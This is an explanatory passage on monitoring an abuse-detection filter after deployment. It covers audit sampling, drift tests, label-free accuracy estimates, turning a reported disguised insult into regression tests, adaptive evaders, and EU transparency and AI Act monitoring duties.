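The site can estimate how much abuse the filter misses by having people label a random sample of published comments. The filter lets 97,220 comments through each day, and 200 of them (0.21%) are abusive, so a random audit of 1,000 would find about two. If it finds two, the 95% confidence interval for the abusive share is about 0.02% to 0.7%, or 24 to 700 missed comments a day. Since the filter catches 1,800 abusive comments a day, its recall could be anywhere between 72% and 99%.

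An audit of this size can detect a collapse but not a gradual decline. If adding dots let through half of the abuse that the filter used to catch, daily misses would rise to 1,100 and the audit would find about 11. If misses doubled to 400, the audit would still find two or fewer on about 22% of days. Combining a week of audits narrows the interval to between 0.11% and 0.34% if they find 14 abusive comments among 7,000.

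The site can get more from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where it expects misses, just below the threshold of 0.8. Suppose the scores divide the published comments like this:

| Score | Comments | Abusive | Audited | Comments represented by each audited one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 5,000 | 150 | 300 | 16.7 |
| Below 0.4 | 92,220 | 50 | 700 | 131.7 |

The audit now finds about nine abusive comments instead of two. To correct for the uneven sampling, the site multiplies each one by the number in the last column, so nine abusive comments found near the threshold give an estimate of 150. The standard error of the estimated total falls from 139 comments to 95. A purely random audit would need about 2,150 labels to match that.

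Sampling even more heavily near the threshold would be a mistake. With 700 audited comments there and 300 elsewhere, the audit would find 21 abusive comments, but the standard error would rise to 128 because each low-scoring abusive comment it found would represent 307 others.

The audit is least reliable for abusive comments that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. On about two days in three, the audit in the table misses all 50 low-scoring abusive comments, so the estimate comes out near 150 instead of 200. Dots like those that lowered Perspective's score to 11% would add misses to this group. A site that audited only comments near the threshold would never find these errors.

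Pinterest's daily audit gives every item some chance of selection, including items without a risk score. The chance is roughly proportional to the item's views multiplied by its risk score. In three policy areas, the audit found 6 to 11 times as many violating items for the same number of labels when it used the risk score. In a simulation, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself did.

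Dobi and colleagues also count views instead of items. They measure

prevalence = views of violating items / views of all items

By this measure, one abusive comment with 10,000 readers matters more than a hundred with ten readers each.

A language model labels Pinterest's samples, which costs far less than human review but adds errors of its own. If the labeller has recall r and false-positive rate f, and the true share is θ, then

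measured share = r · θ + f · (1 − θ)

θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

If the labeller had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the comment site would measure 0.285% instead of the true 0.206%, or 277 missed comments a day instead of 200. When abuse is this rare, the labeller's false alarms distort the result more than its misses do. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect until staff have rerun the labelling and specialists have checked the items that most influenced the estimate.

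### Detecting drift

Labels take time, but the filter's scores are available at once. A drift detector compares recent scores with older ones and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. On the comment site, this could work as follows:

1. Choose a reference window, such as 1,000 comments from a month when audits showed the filter working well. These should not be training texts, which the model may score differently.
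2. Take 1,000 comments from the latest day and collect the scores for both groups.
3. For every possible score, compare the share of each group below it, and find the largest gap. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If 90% of the old comments and 83% of the new ones score below 0.2, and no other gap is larger, the result is 0.07.
4. Raise an alarm if the gap is too large to be chance. Two samples of 1,000 from the same source differ by more than 0.061 only 5% of the time, so 0.07 is an alarm.

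A classifier with ten labels needs ten such tests, and dividing the 5% significance level by ten keeps the overall false alarm rate no higher than 5%. A site that tests every day at that overall level should still expect a false alarm about every three weeks.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many versions of this procedure on images altered in various ways. The best version, which used the classifier's own probabilities, detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. Shifts that affected only some of the images were harder to detect. With 1,000 images, the detection rate was 84% when all were altered and 54% when a tenth were.

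Evasion on the comment site would change far less than a tenth of the traffic. If the dots spread, the share of comments scoring above 0.8 would fall from 2.78% to 1.88%, a gap of 0.009. Samples of 1,000 comments would be too small to detect it. The site already scores every comment, though, so it could compare two full days, for which the alarm level is about 0.006. That would detect the dots, but a harmless change of topic could easily produce a gap of the same size. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant difference even between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because people had drawn the sixes slightly differently. This difference did not reduce accuracy.

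An alarm is therefore a reason to label some comments. To choose them, the researchers trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then checked the original classifier on the inputs that looked most typical of the new batch. This separated harmful shifts from harmless ones with a hundredth to a thousandth of the labels needed to check every input. They don't offer the method as a defence against attackers, who can change the inputs without changing the distribution the test examines.

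There is less evidence on text. *DetAIL* (2022) describes a 2021 study that applied standard drift tests to text classifiers and concluded that text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text, need their own detectors. *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (2023), a systematic review, notes that labelled examples of drift in text are rare, so researchers have little data for testing detectors. It still seems worth running drift tests on embeddings as well as scores, because a new topic can change the embeddings before it visibly affects the scores.

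### Estimating accuracy without labels

A drift test shows that something has changed but not how many mistakes the filter now makes. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, which is usually too high. The ten invented predictions in the discussion of coverage had an average confidence of 80%, but only 70% were right.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence. On labelled examples, the developer finds the confidence t at which

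share of examples with confidence below t = error rate

Three of the ten predictions were wrong, so t must be a confidence threshold with three predictions below it, such as 0.70. On new, unlabelled traffic, the estimated error rate is the share of predictions with confidence below 0.70. If that share is 40%, the estimated accuracy is 60%. The method assumes that the number of predictions below 0.70 will still match the number of mistakes after the traffic changes, although the low-confidence predictions don't have to be the mistaken ones.

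On Amazon reviews, the estimates were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. On CivilComments, a dataset of comments from news sites, they were off by about 7 points, compared with 11 for average confidence after temperature scaling. Estimates that far off are not much use for a filter with an error rate of 1.2%. The errors were larger for images from subgroups missing from the training data, reaching 18 points in one test.

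Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose comments containing the word "clown" become twice as common. This could be because a circus is in town or because people have started using the word as an insult. The texts and the filter's scores could be the same in both cases, but the correct labels differ, so no calculation from the texts and scores alone can give the right accuracy for both.

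Evasion is a particularly bad case for this method. When a disguise lowers an abusive comment's score from 0.9 to 0.1, the label changes but the model's confidence stays at 90%, so the estimated accuracy would stay the same while recall collapsed. Accuracy is also the wrong measure when abuse is rare, as *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper's tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each label, so it can estimate recall and precision too. But it was tested on images and still relies on the model's own outputs, so a filter that is confidently wrong about a new disguise would probably make MOVAL's estimates wrong as well.

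### What the system's own records show

A system that abstains and has fallbacks produces other measurements without extra labelling. None measures errors directly, and each can rise for several reasons.

| Measurement | What a rise could mean | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comments withheld | A new topic, an attack on the abstention rule or a faulty update | Whether it began with a release, and which accounts it affects |
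| Use of each fallback | A slow classifier, or more difficult comments | Response times |
| Reviewers' overturn rate | More false alarms, less abuse in the traffic, or new guidelines | The number of overturned labels as well as the rate |
| Comments published unchecked | An outage, or comments built to be slow | Whether other comments are getting scores on time |

The overturn rate, the share of the filter's labels that reviewers reverse, is easy to misread. On the quiet day with only 500 abusive comments, it would rise from 35% to 69%, though the number of overturned flags would only rise from 980 to 995. A falling rate doesn't always mean the filter has improved, because tired reviewers may have started accepting its labels without thinking.

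The volume of unchecked text and the use of fallbacks can rise within minutes, so both should have automatic alarms like the one that alerted Gmail's engineers ten minutes into the January outage.

News events and attacks can both raise the withheld share. Suppose it rises from 5% to 8%, or 3,000 more comments a day. If 2,700 of these come from new accounts, which write a fifth of all comments, the withheld share has risen from 5% to 18.5% for new accounts and only from 5% to 5.4% for everyone else. A rise concentrated in new accounts suggests an attack. An election result would probably raise the share among established commenters too, and the withheld comments would be worded differently but concentrated on one subject. Other signs of an attack include near-identical texts, odd characters, scores clustered just below a threshold, and accounts that post a slightly altered comment right after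 one is withheld.

These signs can mislead, because big news also attracts new users, and abusers may take advantage of it. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*, the platforms say that elections, health crises and conflicts increase some risks. Labelling a hundred of the additional comments is the quickest way to find the cause. Until then, the site can limit how many comments each new account may add to the review queue, which does little harm if the cause is news.

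### From a reader's report to a new test case

Suppose a reader reports the comment "They are $tupid and 1gnorant". Staff first save the original text, the score, the version of the filter and the path the comment took through the system. They need the original text because the clean-up step may remove the characters that caused the failure. According to the record, the filter returned a score of 0.12 on time, so the fault lies in the model or the clean-up step rather than in a missed deadline or a fallback.

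Next, two moderators label the comment without seeing the score or each other's answer. If they disagree, a third decides. Not every report reveals a mistake by the filter. When widely viewed violations keep appearing in Pinterest's audits, specialists attribute them to unclear rules, new threats or labelling errors. Only some of these causes require changing a model. If the comment site's moderators disagree because the guidelines are vague, someone should rewrite them.

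Here they agree that the comment is abusive. A tester turns it into a group of cases:

| Text | Correct label | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| They are $tupid and 1gnorant | abusive | The reported failure |
| What a $tupid, worthless man | abusive | The same disguise in another sentence |
| They are stupid and ignorant | abusive | The insult without the disguise |
| I spent $tupid money on tickets | acceptable | The disguise without abuse |
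| The tickets cost $50 | acceptable | An ordinary use of the symbol |

The last two cases check that a repair is not too broad. A rule that turned every "$" into "s" would change "$50" to "s50", and a model retrained only on abusive examples might learn that a dollar sign inside a word means abuse. A better rule converts the symbol only when letters follow it directly. The team can release such a rule within days and add examples to the training data for the model's next version. It should keep the cases in the table out of that data so that they remain a valid test.

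The retest covers the new cases, the list of serious past failures, a sample of ordinary comments and a fresh attack on the repaired filter. Ordinary comments matter because a repair can break what used to work. *STRAL* (2026) reports that, in a test on security alerts rather than text, one way of updating a detector gained 3,000 detections but lost 2,328 that the old version had made, a loss that the net gain of 672 would have hidden.

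After a shadow run and release, the site can run the repaired filter over the past month's published comments. This removes older abuse that used the same disguise and shows how common the disguise was before anyone reported it.

### Evaders who adapt to each repair

Suppose a repair takes ten days to build and test, and evaders find a new disguise four days after its release. The filter then handles the current disguise for only four days of each 14-day cycle, or 29% of the time. If a quick rule cuts the repair time to three days, the cycle shortens to seven days and the figure rises to 57%. In this example, repairing faster is a more reliable way to raise that figure than hoping each repair will last longer.

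The site can also slow the evaders down by delaying comments from new accounts for an hour. Evaders learn by posting a comment and seeing whether it appears, so the delay limits each account to one result an hour. An attack such as E2A, which averaged 39 queries, would take more than a day and a half from one account. But people can open many accounts, and the delay annoys honest newcomers.

The random audit is a better measure of progress than the stored test cases, since its sample comes from whatever people are posting now.

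### What platforms publish under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires companies to report how accurate their automated moderation is. These reports used to differ in format, but a common template took effect in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). The first reports to use the template cover the second half of 2025 and appeared in 2026.

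Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the overall figures from eight platforms. The table gives them in percent. The last column is not in the reports. It follows from the other three, because for a given precision and recall, accuracy depends only on how common violations are:

share of items that break the rules = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 · recall + recall / precision)

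| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 96 | 52 | under 1 |
| Instagram | 100 | 97 | 73 | under 2 |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 98 | 87 | about 7 |
| Pinterest | 92 | 96 | 93 | about 74 |
| Snapchat | 84 | 94 | 95 | impossible (over 100) |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 | about 96 |
| X | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 | about 75 |
| YouTube | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 | about 1 |

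If each platform's three figures describe the same set of items, those sets differ greatly between platforms. Violations can't make up 96% of everything people post on TikTok, so its figures probably describe items that its systems or users had already flagged. Facebook's implied share of violations is low, which looks more like ordinary traffic, where high recall is much harder to achieve. TikTok's higher recall therefore isn't evidence that it misses less than Facebook. Snapchat's figures can't all come from one set of items, though averages over countries or different systems could produce them.

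If 1.1% of items broke the rules, a program that flagged nothing would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%. YouTube separately reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements. The recall of 0.15% may reflect an unusual definition of the term rather than a filter that misses nearly everything, but the number alone isn't enough to tell.

The platforms also break down their figures differently. They must report these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all of them. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead. The reports also conflict with the EU's public database of individual moderation decisions. YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative under its terms for user content, but the database contains about 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues found substantial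 inconsistencies between the two sources for all eight platforms.

Outside reviewers check only a few moderation decisions. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Like the figure for YouTube's appeals, this one covers only contested decisions, not moderation as a whole.

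For the figures to be comparable, every platform would have to audit a random sample of its traffic, count errors in the same way, and publish the sample size and the share of violations with the results. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found the law's requirement underspecified. It also showed how to estimate a comment filter's recall by sampling some score ranges more heavily than others, much as in the audit above.

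### Monitoring under Article 72 of the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which applies only to the high-risk systems described earlier, requires the company that supplies a system to keep monitoring it after sale. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72* summarises the duty as monitoring performance systematically, collecting data on how the system works in real use, and using those data to update its risk assessment. The company must have a written plan for this. Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents.

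The article sets no audit size, maximum error rate or deadline for repairs. The Digital Omnibus dropped the idea of a compulsory common format for the plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, according to the law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The starting date may depend on the type of system. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, two years before the other high-risk rules for such products. A company that sells a classifier as part of a medical device should therefore check the amended law now, because some duties may start before 2028.
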